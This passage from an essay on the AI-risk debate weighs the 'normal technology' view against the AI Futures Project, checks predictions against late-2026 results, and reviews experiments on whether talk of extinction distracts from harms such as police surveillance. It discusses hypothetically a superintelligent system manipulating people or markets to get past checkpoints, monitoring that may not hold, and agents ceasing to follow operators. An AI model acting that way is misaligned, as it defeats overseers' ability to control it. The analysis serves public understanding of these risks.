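Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligent system might get past the later checkpoints by manipulating people or markets. Surveillance suggests a simpler problem, that people may not stop at a checkpoint even when nobody is manipulating them. New Orleans police received live face recognition alerts for about two years, although city rules didn't allow it. A checkpoint protects people only if somebody notices when a system reaches it and has the power to stop the system.

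The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus only partly fits this camp. In *AI risk ≠ AGI risk* (2023), he wrote that his immediate worry was "mediocre AI", which is unreliable but has access to many people and systems. He argued that power, not intelligence, matters most, since a single idiot with the nuclear codes could destroy the world. But he also called language models a dress rehearsal for technology that might be harder to control, and insisted that it was "not an either/or situation".

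The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that expects AI to improve much faster, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*. The paper argues that the most aggressive users, not the most cautious, set the pace of adoption. While hospitals were discussing sepsis tools, doctors started using ChatGPT. The paper cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used it for clinical decisions.

The group agrees that monitoring and restricted access are valuable while AI is close to human level, because they give people more time. It doubts they would hold against a far more capable system, and compares them to relying on a good password against a hostile intelligence agency. It also rejects the category of speculative risk, since nobody has an objective probability for nuclear war either. On the prediction site Metaculus, a quarter of forecasters put the chance of nuclear war before 2050 below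 16%, and another quarter put it above 40%. In early March 2020, some people dismissed a Covid pandemic as too speculative to worry about.

Covid is a convenient example for the group, which admits that other scares came to nothing. Still, its main point seems right and fits Price's rule that only near-certainty justifies ignoring a grave risk. Narayanan and Kapoor also want governments to prioritize reducing uncertainty, so the two sides disagree less about research than about what to do before the research is done.

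### Checking the predictions in late 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people, especially in teams, at forecasting political events. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (December 2026) reports a statistical tie between ten professional forecasters and the ten best bots, with the people ahead by 0.26 points per question. They had led by 20 points in spring 2025. The prediction has held so far, but it no longer looks likely to keep holding.

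Narayanan and Kapoor made the same prediction about persuading people to act against their own interests. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't quite refute the prediction, because they had already objected that people often give to charity voluntarily. But it makes human persuaders look much further from the limit of what is possible.

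Brookings's July 2025 assessment has held up less well. It found "not a shred of evidence" that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at the level of a human technician, and concluded that there was still plenty of time to solve alignment. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (November 2026) estimates that when staff gave the company's agents research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the agents completed 46% of them without help.

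The prediction that AI would change the economy slowly has held up better. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, a follow-up by Narayanan and Kapoor from May 2026, points to unemployment below 5% and average economic growth. Slow economic change offers little protection against loss of control, which could begin inside an AI company, where adoption is fastest. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge a similar gap in protection against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. *AI is not normal technology*, a reply on the forum LessWrong, argues that a gradual start doesn't show that AI will keep resembling earlier technologies.

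AI's abilities in late 2026 therefore support the AI Futures Project's view of how capable systems would become, but they don't show whether capable systems will disobey. The argument against alarm now depends less on AI staying weak and more on people catching bad behaviour in time. The surveillance record gives little reason to expect that where agencies work in secret.

### Does worrying about later distract from now?

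Someone can think surveillance deserves more attention than loss of control without thinking loss of control is unlikely. Surveillance harms identifiable people today, which is a good reason to act on it. But that harm is almost no evidence about how likely loss of control is, as the likelihood ratio of about 1.1 in the earlier invented example suggested.

Critics often argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms. The best-known example is the *Nature* editorial that Price criticises. Richards and colleagues argue that governments can pass only a limited number of laws a year and researchers can't study everything, so making extinction a global priority would take effort away from problems such as privacy and the misuse of AI by authoritarian governments.

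Swoboda and colleagues broke down the charge of distraction into four supposed effects of talk about existential risk: it increases hype and investment, gives technology executives more influence, and lets companies steer debate, and politicians steer legislation, towards the future. They asked whether each effect exists, whether the talk causes it and whether it would distract anyone. For example, investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold from 2022 to $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains this more simply than talk about existential risk does. On legislation, California's governor signed bills on deepfakes but vetoed one aimed at catastrophic risk.

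The researchers conclude that little evidence supports the charge that one debate crowds out another, though they accept that some trade-offs are real. One of them works at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on existential risk, so the analysis isn't from a neutral party. Its examples are also selective, but critics who make the charge should still provide evidence for it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim in three experiments with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news items about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated different outcomes of AI. The table shows how the existential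 risk items changed the ratings.

| Rating | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not reported | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not reported | +0.12, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not reported | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1 to 10) | Not reported | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |

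The fall of 0.42 is the only sign of distraction. After correction for the large number of hypotheses tested, its p-value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. In that experiment, participants in every group thought AI more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones. Reading about extinction made people somewhat more worried about extinction but had no consistent effect on their other worries.

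The experiments are good evidence against the idea that people can worry about only one danger at a time. They are less relevant to budgets and laws, because they measured opinions after five news items, not what legislators or regulators did. If a regulator moves two of its ten inspectors from checking police cameras to studying loss of control, only eight remain to check the cameras, however worried the public is about both.

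The remedies can conflict too. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that restricting powerful models to a few companies might help contain a superintelligence, but would also concentrate power. Letting anyone download the models spreads that power, but leaves nobody able to withdraw a dangerous one. But they think transparency helps against both kinds of risk. Flock's search logs, for example, exposed much of the misuse of its cameras. A log of everything an AI agent does, stored where the agent can't change it, could show operators when the agent stops following their instructions.
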